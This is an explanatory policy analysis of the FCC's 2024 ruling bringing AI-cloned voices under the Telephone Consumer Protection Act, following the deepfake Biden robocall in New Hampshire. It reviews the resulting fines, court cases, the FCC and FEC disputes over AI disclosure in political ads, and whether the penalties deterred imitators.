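# The FCC's response to AI robocalls, judged as a model for governing deepfakes

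## What the FCC did in 2024 and why it could act quickly

The Federal Communications Commission (FCC) is the US agency that regulates telephone, radio, television and cable. In February 2024 it ruled that AI-generated voices fall under the Telephone Consumer Protection Act (TCPA), a 1991 law that restricts robocalls, which are automated calls that play a recorded or artificial voice. Eighteen days earlier, thousands of New Hampshire voters had received a robocall in which a deepfake of President Joe Biden urged them not to vote in the state's primary. (A deepfake is audio, video or an image that AI has made or altered so that a real person appears to say or do something they did not.) That September the FCC fined the political consultant behind the calls $6 million. The FCC's quick use of an existing law looks like a possible model for other agencies, but lawyers, election officials and scholars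 have argued since about how good a model it is.

### The calls of 21 January 2024

The calls went out on a Sunday evening, two days before the primary. A clone of Biden's voice complained that Republicans were pushing Democrats and independents to take part in "their primary" ("What a bunch of malarkey"), advised listeners to "save your vote for the November election", and ended with "Your vote makes a difference in November, not this Tuesday." The advice was false, since voting in a primary doesn't stop anyone from voting in the general election.

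*In the Matter of Steve Kramer* (2024), the FCC order that imposed the fine, shows how little time and money the operation took. Steve Kramer, a consultant who claimed to have worked on campaigns in 38 states, wrote the script himself. At 8:57 on Saturday morning he emailed it to an acquaintance, a street magician familiar with AI tools. The magician used ElevenLabs voice software to make two versions for $150 and sent them to Kramer by 10:13.

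Kramer also chose the caller ID number, which belonged to Kathleen Sullivan, a former chair of the state Democratic Party who was helping to run a campaign to write in Biden's name on the ballot. Showing a false number is called spoofing, and a separate statute, the Truth in Caller ID Act, forbids it when the caller means to defraud or cause harm. Voice Broadcasting placed the calls using the equipment of its affiliate, Life Corporation, and the phone company Lingo Telecom carried many of them onto the public network.

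The FCC counted 9,581 calls by 7:12 that evening. The call-blocking service Nomorobo estimated the total at between 5,000 and 25,000, according to the New Hampshire Department of Justice's *Voter Suppression AI Robocall Investigation Update* (2024). Neither figure shows how many people stayed home. Three recipients who later sued had all recognised the fake and voted anyway, as the U.S. District Court for the District of New Hampshire recorded in *League of Women Voters of New Hampshire v. Steve Kramer* (2025).

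On 6 February the state attorney general named Life Corporation and its owner, Walter Monk, as the source of the calls. Kramer admitted his part only on 26 February, three days after the magician had gone public. The FCC finished its ruling before the public knew who had ordered the calls, which it could do because the ruling did not decide whether anyone was guilty.

### Where the speed came from

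The FCC had started work on the question before the New Hampshire calls. On 16 November 2023 it opened a Notice of Inquiry on AI in calls and texts, a formal request for comments that does not commit the agency to act. In the notice, the FCC wrote that voice cloning appeared to fall within the existing restrictions. On 16 January 2024, five days before the calls, 26 state attorneys general urged the FCC to treat any AI-generated human voice as "artificial" under the TCPA.

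The FCC's chair, Jessica Rosenworcel, proposed the ruling on 31 January, and the commissioners adopted it on 2 February. On 6 February the agency ordered Lingo to stop carrying illegal robocalls. On 8 February it released the ruling, *Implications of Artificial Intelligence Technologies on Protecting Consumers from Unwanted Robocalls* (2024), which took effect immediately. The law firm Davis Wright Tremaine, in *FCC Declares AI Robocalls Subject to Federal Telemarketing Regulation* (2024), thought the chair was responding to both the New Hampshire calls and the attorneys general, which seems right. The calls probably determined when the FCC acted but had little effect on what it decided, because it had sketched that answer in November. The ruling came eighteen days after the calls, but twelve weeks, counted from November, is a fairer measure of how long the work took.

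The FCC could also act quickly because it issued a declaratory ruling, which states what existing law already means. To make a new binding rule, an agency must normally publish a proposal, take comments, respond to the important ones, and publish the final text at least 30 days before it takes effect. That usually takes many months and can take years. Here the commissioners only had to agree on the meaning of a phrase in a statute, which they did in eleven numbered paragraphs. They also faced no opposition, writing that "No commenter opposes these conclusions."

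### How the ruling works

Under the TCPA, anyone who wants to play a message in "an artificial or prerecorded voice" to a home line must first get permission from the person being called, which the statute terms "prior express consent", unless there is an emergency or an exemption applies. A parallel clause covers mobile phones. Congress did not define "artificial" or "prerecorded voice", and the FCC's reasoning fills that gap:

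1. A cloned voice is "artificial" because no person is speaking the words. The FCC could point to a 2023 appeals court decision, *Trim v. Reward Zone USA*, whose description of an artificial voice included a humanlike sound "originated by artificial intelligence".
2. If the AI system instead plays back recorded speech, the call uses a "prerecorded voice".
3. Holding a conversation does not change this. In 2020 the FCC had considered soundboards, systems in which a live agent picks recorded clips to play, and had decided that the agent's presence did not take the call outside the law. It applied the same logic to AI that stands in for a live agent.
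4. The caller therefore needs the recipient's prior express consent, which must be in writing if the call is telemarketing. The message must also identify whoever is responsible for it.

None of these steps depends on deception. The FCC accepted that some AI-voiced calls deceive nobody but held that they still need consent. By the same logic, a perfect imitation of the president would not break this provision if it were played only to people who had agreed to receive such calls. The TCPA regulates unwanted calls, and the FCC was using it against a fraud that happened to be committed through them.

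The FCC did not need its finding about AI to cover the Biden message. Kramer's calls played an audio file, so they used a "prerecorded voice" however that voice was made. The ruling matters more for software that generates speech during the call.

Under the TCPA, the FCC can fine callers, state attorneys general can pursue them, and recipients can sue for $500 per violation, which a court may triple if the violation was knowing or willful. In its press release, the FCC (2024) stressed the benefit to the states, arguing that attorneys general could previously target the scam an AI voice was used for and could now target the use of the voice itself.

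### Verdicts on the speed

Much of the early comment was admiring. Commissioner Geoffrey Starks thanked Rosenworcel for her "prompt action" and argued that agencies with existing authority should use it while Congress works on something broader. The law firm Troutman Pepper Locke (2024) called the ruling "quick and unanimous", and an article on the legal site JD Supra described the FCC as "moving at rapid speed". Two days before the ruling, New Hampshire's attorney general, John Formella, had also praised "fast action", but he was referring to the tracing of the calls.

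The lawyers had reservations about how the FCC described its ruling. Its press release was headlined "FCC Makes AI-Generated Voices in Robocalls Illegal". Davis Wright Tremaine wrote that the FCC "confirms" the reach of existing restrictions. Kelley Drye, in *FCC Declares TCPA Restrictions Apply to AI-Generated Calls*, used "clarify" and added that such calls are unlawful only where the caller lacks consent. Another JD Supra article noted that the ruling "does not impose a total ban", despite what some headlines suggested. Law firms made mistakes too. Troutman Pepper Locke told its readers that AI calls now required written consent, which is true only of telemarketing calls.

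The firms are right about the law. A declaratory ruling cannot outlaw anything that the statute allows, and the commissioners used the word "confirm". The FCC later used the milder phrase "illegal in many cases" in its consumer guide. It could move quickly because it was changing so little. The ruling added certainty, which Starks said state attorneys general needed. That certainty has some value, since two of the industry commenters believed the plain words of the TCPA already covered AI voices and still asked the FCC for "clear and explicit guidance".

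Speed also includes the time it takes to punish someone, and an earlier case is a good comparison. In 2020 two conservative activists, John Burkman and Jacob Wohl, arranged robocalls telling voters that if they voted by mail, police and debt collectors could use their personal details. The FCC (2023) fined them for 1,141 calls made to mobile phones without consent. Davis Wright Tremaine had covered the proposed fine almost two years earlier in *FCC Proposes Record $5 Million TCPA Fine for 1,100 Prerecorded Election Robocalls* (2021).

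| | Burkman and Wohl | Kramer |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Calls | 26 August and 14 September 2020 | 21 January 2024 |
| FCC proposes a fine | 24 August 2021 | 23 May 2024 |
| FCC adopts the fine | 5 June 2023 | 26 September 2024 |
| First call to fine | about 33 months | about 8 months |
| Amount | $5,134,500 | $6,000,000 |
| Law applied | TCPA | Truth in Caller ID Act |

The FCC was about four times as fast against Kramer as against Burkman and Wohl, even though the pair had been easier to identify because their recording gave their names. The AI ruling does not explain the difference. The law blog Inside Global Tech (2024) notes that the FCC did not accuse Kramer of violating the TCPA. It fined him for the spoofed number instead. Most of the difference arose after the FCC had proposed its fines. Burkman and Wohl contested theirs, arguing that the dialing companies were to blame and that political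 calls were exempt, and the FCC took 21 months to reach a final order. Kramer had already confessed in public and sent no substantive reply, so the FCC took only four months. The investigation was also faster, taking four months instead of twelve, but Kramer's interviews about what he did make his case a weak test of the FCC's speed.

### What a quick interpretation costs

The FCC's interpretation of the law had force only if courts followed it, and when the FCC ruled, courts in much of the country had little choice but to do so. Under the Hobbs Act, anyone challenging a final FCC order must petition a federal appeals court within 60 days, as the National Consumer Law Center (NCLC) explains. By Troutman Pepper Locke's count, seven federal appeals courts had concluded that district courts, where TCPA suits begin, therefore had to follow the FCC's reading of the law.

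The Supreme Court ended that on 20 June 2025 in *McLaughlin Chiropractic Associates v. McKesson*. The TCPA restricts unsolicited advertisements sent to a "telephone facsimile machine" (Faegre Drinker, *Supreme Court Decides McLaughlin Chiropractic Associates v McKesson Corp*, 2025), and the case concerned an FCC reading that excluded faxes received through an online service. The justices held, six to three, that district courts in civil enforcement cases must interpret the statute themselves. Those courts owe the agency's view "appropriate respect" but need not adopt it, according to the summary on SCOTUSblog's page for *McLaughlin Chiropractic Associates, Inc. v. McKesson Corporation*. A company sued over an AI voice can now ask the judge to reject the 2024 ruling, even after the 60 days have run out.

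The FCC has long treated a text message as a "call", but courts are divided on the question. In January 2026 a federal judge in Texas agreed that texts are "telephone calls" under the TCPA's do-not-call provision, but relied on the word's ordinary meaning around 1991, as JD Supra reported. A month later a Georgia court threw out a do-not-call suit over texts from 1800Flowers, which Hogan Lovells described as part of a growing split. In August the Seventh Circuit, one of the appeals courts that had once treated FCC readings as binding, held that texts are not "telephone calls" for such suits, according to WilmerHale's *Seventh Circuit Rules that Text Messages are not Telephone Calls* (2026).

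The AI-voice ruling has played little part in the litigation over the Biden calls. In March 2025, before *McLaughlin*, the New Hampshire district court let a TCPA claim against Voice Broadcasting and Life Corporation go ahead. The judge relied heavily on older FCC rulings about who "initiates" a call, but mentioned the AI ruling only in a footnote. The companies had not disputed that the voice was artificial or prerecorded. In October 2025, after *McLaughlin*, a magistrate judge found Kramer liable by default. The TCPA analysis in that *Report and Recommendation* (2025) quotes the statute and does not mention the ruling. The Center Square reported that the district judge accepted the recommendations. The court did not decide whether to follow the FCC's reading, and did not need to.

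That is fairly good for the FCC's position. A judge who has never read the ruling can still reach the same result from the word "artificial", but would find it much harder to conclude that "telephone call" covers a text message. TCPAWorld, in *AI Calls After McLaughlin* (2025), accordingly told companies that they still need consent.

The TCPA's coverage is less certain in borderline cases. In January 2026 the Ninth Circuit held that a texted video was not a call made "using" a prerecorded voice, because the recipient had to press play (Kelley Drye, *TCPA Tracker*, 2026). By that reasoning, the TCPA still covers a robocall that starts talking when someone answers, but probably not a cloned voice attached to a text. Starks had asserted in 2024 that it covered voice cloning in texts too. Courts continue to receive cases that could force a direct answer, including a proposed class action in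 Texas against a law firm accused of soliciting clients with AI-voiced calls (Law360, *Mass Tort Firms Hit With Suit Over AI Solicitation Calls*).

The FCC itself can also change course. In October 2026, it was considering a conservative group's request to loosen the rules on political robocalls, including those with AI-generated voices, before the November midterms, according to AP's *FCC considers allowing more political robocalls before midterms* (2026).

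## What the ruling covers and what it leaves out

Suppose a political group that no campaign controls clones a candidate's voice and records it promising to abolish Social Security, a promise the candidate has never made. The group calls from its own number and wants as many voters as possible to hear the clip. Its obligations under federal law depend mostly on how it distributes the clip.

### One recording, four channels

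The group needs each recipient's prior express consent to play the clip in robocalls to cellphones. According to the FCC's consumer guide *Political Campaign Robocalls and Robotexts Rules*, the message must also begin by stating who is calling and must give the caller's phone number. The group needs no consent to call home landlines, but it may play the clip at most three times on each line in any 30 days, and it must identify itself and stop calling anyone who opts out.

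A television station has to disclose who sponsored the ad, but no federal rule requires anyone to disclose that a voice in it is fake. If a rival candidate bought the ad, the station could not reject it for being false. Carr (2024) pointed out in *Statement of Commissioner Brendan Carr, Dissenting* that broadcasters have no "power of censorship" over candidates' ads, and the FCC said 40 years earlier that this restriction protects even libellous ones. If the group posts the clip on social media instead, the FCC has no authority over it.

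| Where the clip goes | Does the voter have to agree first? | Other federal conditions |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Robocall to a cellphone | Yes | Caller identifies itself and honours requests to stop |
| Robocall to a home landline | No | Caller identifies itself; three calls in 30 days; an opt-out |
| Television ad | No | Station discloses the sponsor; no AI label |
| Social media post | No | None from the FCC; no AI label |

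Under the 2024 ruling, whether a call is allowed depends on the channel and on consent, so these answers would be the same if the recording were genuine. A campaign that robocalls cellphones with a real message from its own candidate needs the same consent, because the voice is "prerecorded". An impressionist who dialled voters by hand and lied to them in the candidate's voice would need no consent, because a person would be speaking.

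Other laws do address deception. The Truth in Caller ID Act would apply if the group had spoofed its number to cause harm, and AP notes that some state and federal laws forbid deceiving or intimidating voters. Those laws would matter more if the fake candidate had given a false election date, since they are harder to apply to a made-up policy promise.

In the ruling, the FCC argued that consent protects people from being fooled. It said the requirement "arms consumers with the right not to receive such calls", in a passage quoted by the Daily Dot, and that those who get one anyway at least know to be cautious. The second claim assumes people know the law. Someone who picks up the phone and hears the president is unlikely to wonder whether they ever agreed to the call. New Hampshire's secretary of state, David Scanlan, condemned the Biden calls as voter suppression, which is an objection to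 what the message told people to do. The ruling does not address that objection.

### How much of the election traffic the TCPA reaches

On the day the ruling came out, the consumer advocacy group Public Citizen published *FCC Bans Deepfake Robocalls But Can't Solve the Larger Problem*, in which its president, Robert Weissman, thanked the FCC for a "desperately needed rule" but argued that it would not protect elections. He wrote that the TCPA applies "only in limited measure" to election calls because its restriction on artificial voices "generally does not apply to non-commercial calls and non-profits". He added that the Biden calls were illegal for other reasons.

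Weissman was right about landlines. The exemption for noncommercial calls to homes dates from 1992, according to the FCC's (2020) order revising it. The FCC limited the number of calls only because Congress required it to in the TRACED Act, an anti-robocall law. The FCC (2021) reasoned that three calls would give noncommercial callers "several opportunities over a month-long period to convey their message". Tax-exempt nonprofits have the same allowance, according to the rule in the eCFR, the online edition of federal regulations. The limit makes sense against nuisance calls but does very little against fraud, because an operation like Kramer's needs only one call per voter.

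"Limited measure" is a fair description of the landline rules but not of the cellphone rules, and nearly every voter now carries a cellphone. The exemption for political calls covers only residential lines, and the FCC tells campaigns in its guide that they may not robocall a cellphone without consent. The FCC had already rejected the idea that political calls to cellphones are exempt when it fined Burkman and Wohl. A federal court later found Kramer liable under the TCPA.

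There is also a gap for texts. Under the FCC's guide, a campaign needs consent to text a cellphone with an autodialer but not to send messages manually. Some systems have a person send thousands of texts an hour by repeatedly clicking "send". In May 2026 Joe Shields petitioned the FCC to treat such systems as autodialers, and the agency invited comments in *Consumer and Governmental Affairs Bureau Seeks Comment on Petition for Expedited Waiver* (2026). If the clicking counts as manual sending, the group with the Social Security clip could text people a link to it without their consent.

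### Deepfakes online

Most of the commentators who welcomed the ruling also said that it did not cover the internet. Swenson (2024), in *It seems like something from the far-off future*, quoted Josh Lawson, who directed work on AI and democracy at the Aspen Institute. He expected personalised spam to reach voters "by phone, text and social media" whatever the FCC did, because the worst offenders already know that they are breaking the law. The political reform group Issue One called the ruling "a positive step, but it's not enough" and wanted Congress to prohibit deceptive AI in elections.

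In an article for The Conversation (2024), Joan Donovan, who teaches journalism and emerging media at Boston University, put more weight on how social media works. Disinformation travels faster than the truth and people make money from it, so she wanted platforms designed to favour "timely, accurate, local knowledge". She also wanted state and federal authorities to investigate vigorously when someone uses technology to suppress votes.

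Lawson's argument is a reason to doubt any ban, including the one Issue One asked for, but it applies best to people who hide. Some well-known political fakes came from people who were easy to find. The Regulatory Review's *Artificial Intelligence in Political Campaigns* recounts that Florida governor Ron DeSantis's presidential campaign shared AI-generated images of Donald Trump hugging the health official Anthony Fauci. A campaign with lawyers and a candidate to protect would probably obey a clear rule. The FCC could not write one for social media, so the obvious agency to do it was the Federal Election Commission (FEC), which enforces federal campaign finance law.

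### Two agencies, no new rule

Public Citizen began pressing the FEC before the New Hampshire calls to declare that a malicious deepfake of an opponent violates federal campaign law, which forbids candidates and their agents from fraudulently misrepresenting themselves as speaking for another candidate or party. In June 2023 the commissioners split 3–3 on whether to take comments, a result Public Citizen called "a shocking failure". The group filed a second petition in July, according to Roll Call's *Group pushing FEC on deepfake ads submitting new petition* (2023). The FEC then asked for comments and received more than 2,000.

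While that petition was pending, the FCC tried to act on its own. Before the text of its proposal came out, Davis Wright Tremaine's *Two FCC Actions on AI* explained that the agency planned to require disclosure without banning anything. The July 2024 proposal would have required broadcasters to announce on air when a political ad contained AI-generated content, and would have imposed similar duties on some cable and satellite services. It would have covered both candidate and issue ads. The FCC said it intended to finish the rule before Election Day.

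Carr, then one of the FCC's Republican commissioners, dissented at length. His best-known objection was that viewers would see labels "on some screens but not others". The same ad would carry a warning on broadcast television and none on a streaming service, because the FCC has no power over streaming or social media. He asked whether people would conclude that an online ad without a warning must be real. He offered no evidence that they would, but the worry is reasonable. It applies directly to the Social Security clip, which the group could move online.

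He also objected to the proposal's definition of AI-generated content, which included depictions made with "computational technology or other machine-based system". He thought this was so broad that lawyers would tell clients to label every ad, making the labels useless to viewers. The proposal also asked whether stations should have to act on a tip from a "credible third party", a requirement he expected partisans to exploit. And he did not see how the FCC could punish a station for airing a candidate's unlabelled ad when federal law required the station to air it.

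The patchwork complaint applies to the robocall ruling too, since an identical fake needs consent on a cellphone but not on a landline. Carr had still joined the unanimous vote for that ruling five months earlier. The ruling and the proposed ad labels differ in legal basis, because Congress had told the FCC to restrict artificial voices in phone calls but had given it no comparable instruction about AI in ads. The Institute for Free Speech (2024), which opposes limits on political speech, made this point to the FCC, arguing that Congress "knows how to require disclaimers" and has repeatedly required them for political ads, but never for AI. Carr went further and argued that only the FEC could require disclosures in campaign ads. Americans for Prosperity (2024), a conservative advocacy group, argued that even if an agency had the power to require the labels, they would violate the First Amendment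 because the definitions were too broad and would discourage lawful speech.

The FEC's leaders disagreed about the FCC's plan. Its Republican chairman, Sean Cooksey, warned that the plan would encroach on the FEC's authority and "sow chaos among political campaigns". Its Democratic vice chair, Ellen Weintraub, wrote that the two agencies could complement each other.

In September 2024, the FEC rejected Public Citizen's petition and instead issued a nonbinding interpretive rule stating that the ban on fraudulent misrepresentation applies "irrespective of the technology used". According to The Regulatory Review, the FEC did not specify whether attributing false words to an opponent counts as fraudulent misrepresentation, leaving that to individual cases.

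Public Citizen's petition to the FEC depended on whether the statute forbids more than impersonation. The Republican National Committee argued that it does not, and that the DeSantis campaign's fake images broke no law because the campaign never pretended to be acting for Trump. Even supporters of a rule accepted that the statute binds only candidates and their agents. The group in the Social Security example would therefore be free to post its clip even if the FEC had granted the whole petition.

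In *Concurring Statement of Chairman Sean J. Cooksey*, Cooksey set out what he called "the manifold reasons" for refusing. According to The Regulatory Review, they included the FEC's inexperience with the technology and doubts about its authority. Weintraub conceded that the agency's powers were limited but thought that, had it moved faster, it could have used them before the election, for instance to say whether a disclaimer is enough to make a deepfake lawful. She seems to be right about that much. The FCC had shown in February that an agency can explain how an old statute applies to a new tool without claiming new powers, and the FEC had a petition for more than a year.

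The FCC's proposal was not adopted before the election either. It was still pending that autumn, when the law firm Akin surveyed the agency's work in *FCC Continues Focus on AI, Targeting Robocalls and Political Advertisements*. Carr has since become the FCC's chairman. The Dispute Index's *Political AI robocalls without consent* (2026), an explanatory article last updated in October 2026, mentions federal rules on AI robocalls and on intimate images but none on broadcast ads. The FCC appears to have dropped the proposal without a final vote, though it is unclear whether the agency formally withdrew it.

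### The Club for Growth petition

The ruling protects voters only on cellphones, and by 2026 that protection was being challenged. On 31 August, the Club for Growth, a right-leaning economic policy group, asked the FCC to let callers play noncommercial political messages to cellphones without consent, "including an AI-generated voice". The permission would cover political callers in general, who would have to follow the landline conditions (a limit of three calls in 30 days and an automated opt-out), keep a do-not-call list, and ensure that recipients were not charged for the call.

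The group argues first that the present rules "chill important political speech", and that AI callers could reach more voters, speak to them in more languages and make polls more accurate. Its second argument is that political callers should get equal treatment. They may already robocall landlines without consent, and the FCC already lets some businesses robocall cellphones. The group's president, David McIntosh, wants campaign messages to be treated like notices about deliveries, bank accounts and medical appointments, according to EconoTimes' *Schumer Urges FCC to Reject AI Political Calls as Comment Period Closes* (2026). The group has also said that the calls are not robocalls, which is hard to reconcile with a request to use "an artificial or prerecorded voice".

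The comparison with landlines is fair with respect to deception, since a fake voice misleads people equally well on a landline or a cell phone. But the FCC could also treat both the same by requiring consent for calls to landlines. The comparison with delivery notices is weaker, because someone who gets one has ordered something, and someone whose bank calls has an account there, while a political group would mostly be calling strangers.

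Anna Gomez, the only Democrat among the FCC's three sitting commissioners, opposed the petition in early October. She told AP that it would create "a tsunami of robocalls and misinformation", and in a statement on 8 October she warned of "chaos and deception so close to Election Day". Senator Chuck Schumer, the Democratic leader in the Senate, objected that campaigns could imitate an opponent's voice to mislead voters. The petition does not ask for relief from the duty to identify the caller, so a law-abiding campaign would still have to say who it was before playing the imitation, but the imitation could include things the opponent never said.

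Tim Harper, who leads the elections team at the Center for Democracy and Technology, accepted that other laws against deceiving voters would survive, but worried that the waiver could weaken a major deterrent at a time when "harm has outsized impact". The Burkman and Wohl case supports his concern, because their fine was based on the lack of consent. If the Club for Growth's exemption had existed in 2020, the pair could have made similar calls lawfully under the TCPA by adding an opt-out and meeting the other conditions, even if the message was false. The exemption would not have affected Kramer's fine, which was for spoofing.

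Mekela Panditharatne of the Brennan Center for Justice, a legal institute that works on voting rights, was more worried about AI systems that converse live with voters, which could make false promises about a candidate or manipulate voters with incomplete information. Harper added that voters might not know what the system was doing with their answers. The 2024 ruling covers such systems, but only by requiring consent. If the FCC waived that requirement, AI voices would still be legally "artificial", but the classification would have little effect on political calls.

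Consumer and privacy groups mostly objected to the calls themselves. In the NCLC's *Stop Efforts to Greenlight AI Robocalls Ahead of the Midterms*, Rouzer (2026) predicted more unwanted calls as well as more deepfakes. The Electronic Privacy Information Center (EPIC) argued that unwanted political calls are as disruptive as any others, and that nobody has a workable definition of a "political call". The lack of a definition matters because scammers would have an obvious reason to present their calls as political.

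The FCC took comments until 19 October, fifteen days before the midterms, and AP reported that it could rule by the end of the month. In 2024 Carr had attacked the labelling proposal for arriving "at the eleventh hour" and urged the agency to show restraint so close to an election. Granting this petition would have changed the rules even later in the campaign, although it would have loosened them. But according to EconoTimes, an FCC spokesperson told Al Jazeera that the agency had no plans to move towards an order and that asking for comments was routine.

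The Dispute Index listed the petition as pending on 20 October. There is no sign that the FCC ruled on it before the vote on 3 November or since, so campaigns apparently still need consent before they play an AI voice to a cellphone.

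## Whether the penalties deterred imitators

A consent rule deters fraudsters only if breaking it is likely to bring serious penalties, and the officials who pursued Kramer believed they had shown that it would. NHPR's *Alleged coordinator of faked Biden robocall slapped with $6M fine* reported that when the FCC fined him in September 2024, Rosenworcel warned that anyone who floods phones with such calls "will pay". Formella, the state attorney general, predicted "a strong deterrent signal" to anyone thinking of interfering with an election, by AI or any other means. Kathleen Sullivan, whose number Kramer had used, was more tentative, telling Ramer and Swenson (2024) in *Fake AI-generated Biden robocalls orchestrator faces $6m fine and criminal charges* that she hoped the response would deter "other bad and/or stupid actors".

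| Action | Legal ground | Result |
| --- | --- | --- |
| FCC fine on Kramer | Spoofed caller ID | $6 million, which he refuses to pay |
| FCC case against Lingo | Call attestation | $2 million proposed; settled for $1 million and compliance duties |
| State prosecution of Kramer | Voter suppression and impersonating a candidate | Acquittal on all 22 charges |
| Voters' lawsuit against Kramer | Voting Rights Act, TCPA and two state election laws | $22,500, which he refuses to pay, and an injunction |
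| Same lawsuit against Voice Broadcasting and Life Corporation | Same laws | Consent judgment with a compliance plan |

Only the voters' lawsuit used the TCPA, the statute that the FCC had interpreted in its 2024 ruling.

### The $6 million fine

To fine Kramer for spoofing, the FCC had to find that he meant to defraud or cause harm. Its *Forfeiture Order* (2024) cites three false statements as evidence of fraud: that Biden had recorded the message, that voters needed to "save" their vote, and that the call came from Sullivan's number. The FCC didn't have to show that anyone believed them. It treated the cloned voice as further evidence of Kramer's intent, but it could still have fined him for spoofing if an impressionist had recorded the script.

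The FCC normally fines callers $1,000 per call in mass-spoofing cases. It doubled that for Kramer because his misconduct was intentional, egregious and harmful, and applied the rate to the 3,000 calls its staff had checked, for a total of $6 million. Fining him for all 9,581 calls at that rate would have brought the total to about $19 million. In earlier cases, the agency had reasoned that raising the base amount was unlikely to deter people any better. This is plausible for individuals, since someone who could never pay $6 million has little more to fear from a $19 million fine.

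Large fines against others in his business had not stopped Kramer. Perkins Coie's *FCC Fines Telecom That Transmitted AI-Generated Deepfake Robocalls Impersonating President Biden* (2024) lists two earlier FCC penalties for political robocalls, $10 million against Kenneth Moser in 2020 and the $5 million against Burkman and Wohl, which the FCC imposed only seven months before the Biden calls.

### Why Kramer can decline to pay

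The FCC cannot collect its own fines. It gave Kramer 30 days to pay and warned that if he didn't, it might refer the case to the Justice Department, which would decide whether to sue him. The department has until September 2029, five years from the date of the order, to do so. If it sues, it must prove the whole case again in a federal district court, before a jury if Kramer wants one.

Because of these limits, the Supreme Court in June 2026 upheld the FCC's power to issue fines. The FCC had fined AT&T about $57 million and Verizon about $47 million for failing to protect customers' location data. Both companies paid, then argued that the agency had violated the Seventh Amendment, which guarantees a jury in many civil cases. They relied on *SEC v. Jarkesy*, a 2024 decision in which the Court stopped the Securities and Exchange Commission from imposing fraud penalties through in-house proceedings.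 One appeals court accepted AT&T's argument, but another rejected Verizon's.

The justices sided with the FCC, eight to one. As the Congressional Research Service's *FCC v. AT&T* (2026) explains, they reasoned that an FCC fine's "only legal effect" is to let the Justice Department sue. The fine binds nobody until the department wins a new trial, in which the FCC's findings carry no weight. Until then, the unpaid fine accrues no interest, and the FCC may not hold it against the person in its other proceedings.

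Davis Wright Tremaine's *Supreme Court Upholds FCC Forfeiture Regime, Clarifying Limits of Jarkesy* (2026) still calls the decision a victory for the FCC, because companies often settle to escape long proceedings. But it adds that a collection suit "may take years to materialize, if at all". A phone company that deals with the FCC every year has reasons to pay that a political consultant lacks.

Kramer told Ramer (2025), in *New Hampshire jury acquits consultant behind AI robocalls mimicking Biden*, that he would not pay the fine. Rosenworcel's promise that such callers "will pay" therefore depends on the Justice Department suing to collect. The department has sued over this kind of fine before, when it tried to recover $9.9 million, or $2,000 a call, from Scott Rhodes, a Montana man accused of making 4,959 spoofed calls. Kramer was fined at the same rate, but as of early December 2026 there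 is no public sign of a suit against him. The government would have good evidence, since he told investigators that using Sullivan's number was "a deliberate move". It would still have to persuade jurors that he meant to defraud or harm people, and he has already told one jury that he was trying to warn the public.

### The case for pressing carriers

The FCC got further with Lingo, the phone company that carried many of the calls. Under federal rules, phone companies attach an attestation to each internet-based call, which is an electronic statement of how sure they are that the caller may use the number shown. The FCC's *Notice of Apparent Liability for Forfeiture* (2024) describes three levels:

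- **A:** the company knows its customer and has verified the customer's link to the number.
- **B:** the company knows its customer but has not verified the number.
- **C:** the company has no relationship with whoever started the call.

The attestation is sent with the call, and the recipient's phone company can use it to decide whether to block the call or flag it as suspicious. Lingo gave an A-level attestation to all 3,978 of the Biden calls it put on the network, although the number they displayed belonged to someone who knew nothing about them.

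According to the FCC's *Order* (2024) approving the settlement, Lingo relied on a certification from its customer, Life Corporation, that Life would identify its own customers and check their numbers. Lingo had also researched Life in the past and had 16 years of its calling patterns, so it made no further check. The FCC proposed a $2 million penalty in May 2024. Lingo objected that the agency was applying new rules retroactively, but in August it agreed to pay $1 million, in four instalments according to JD Supra's *Lingo Telecom Enters Consent Decree Over Use of AI*. It also had to appoint a compliance officer, write a manual and train its staff. It admitted the facts but not a violation, so no court has decided whether relying on a customer's promise breaks the attestation rule.

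Perkins Coie saw nothing in the settlement to suggest that Lingo knew what the calls said. The firm described the attestation rules as a tool "unknown to many in the political community" that can reach a vendor who unknowingly takes part in a fraud. That is a large part of the case for putting pressure on carriers instead of callers. Another caller like Kramer can appear at any time and may have little money, but he needs a phone company to call thousands of people, and that company has assets, a continuing business and a regulator it must satisfy.

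The FCC can also threaten carriers without going to court. When it ordered Lingo to stop carrying illegal robocalls in February 2024, it told all other American phone companies that they could refuse all of Lingo's traffic if Lingo did not act within 48 hours. Few carriers could survive being cut off like this. In announcing Kramer's proposed fine, the FCC (2024) credited its actions against active robocall campaigns with a 99% drop in scam calls about car warranties and an 88% monthly drop in calls about student loans.

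Those are the agency's own figures, and they concern scams that ran long enough for someone to block them. Kramer's calls were over in about an hour. Blocking Lingo sixteen days later could not help the voters who had already answered, so only a check before the calls went out would have helped. Even that might not have been enough, because an honest B rating would have made the calls more likely to be flagged but wouldn't have stopped them automatically, and more than half of the 9,581 calls did not enter the network through Lingo. Pressure on carriers still looks more promising than fining callers, because it produced money and new procedures within seven months.

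### The acquittal

The criminal case carried by far the heaviest potential punishment, up to seven years in prison for each felony. In May 2024 New Hampshire charged Kramer with 13 felonies and 13 misdemeanors across four counties. He faced a single trial in Belknap County in June 2025 on 11 felony charges of voter suppression and 11 misdemeanor charges of impersonating a candidate, according to NHPR's *Political operative who admitted to creating fake Biden robocalls found not guilty*.

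Kramer did not deny arranging the calls. He testified that he was getting frequent calls from people using AI in campaigns, that the lack of regulation worried him, and that he had meant the robocalls as a warning. "This is going to be my one good deed this year," he said. The Democratic National Committee had taken away New Hampshire's traditional early place in the calendar and had not sanctioned the January primary, so his lawyers argued that it was a meaningless straw poll and that the voter suppression law did not apply. On impersonation, they argued that the message never gave Biden's name and that he was not a declared candidate in the primary, which he won on write-in votes.

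The jury acquitted Kramer on every count. Ramer wrote that jurors "apparently agreed" with the defence, though a verdict does not show which argument persuaded them. The arguments about the straw poll and the undeclared candidate depended on an unusual primary, so most future defendants could not use them. The argument about Biden's name is easier to reuse, because a cloned voice can mislead listeners even if the message never names the speaker.

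Formella responded that his office's commitment to enforcing election laws "remains steadfast". He had predicted deterrence nine months earlier, when Kramer still faced decades in prison, and had cited "ongoing legal efforts" alongside the fine as part of the warning. An imitator reading about the case after June 2025 would learn that a jury had acquitted Kramer.

### The voters' lawsuit

The League of Women Voters, a nonpartisan group that promotes voting, sued in March 2024 with its New Hampshire branch and three voters who had received the call. Lingo left the case by agreement in March 2025. Voice Broadcasting and Life Corporation accepted a consent judgment that requires them to follow a plan to prevent similar calls, according to the League. Kramer never appeared, and on 21 November 2025 the court entered a default judgment against him on all four counts.

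A defendant who defaults concedes the facts alleged in the complaint, so the magistrate judge only had to decide whether those facts amounted to a violation of the law. The TCPA applies to whoever "initiates" a call. She found Kramer liable for the acts of the companies that dialled for him, although he had not dialled anyone himself.

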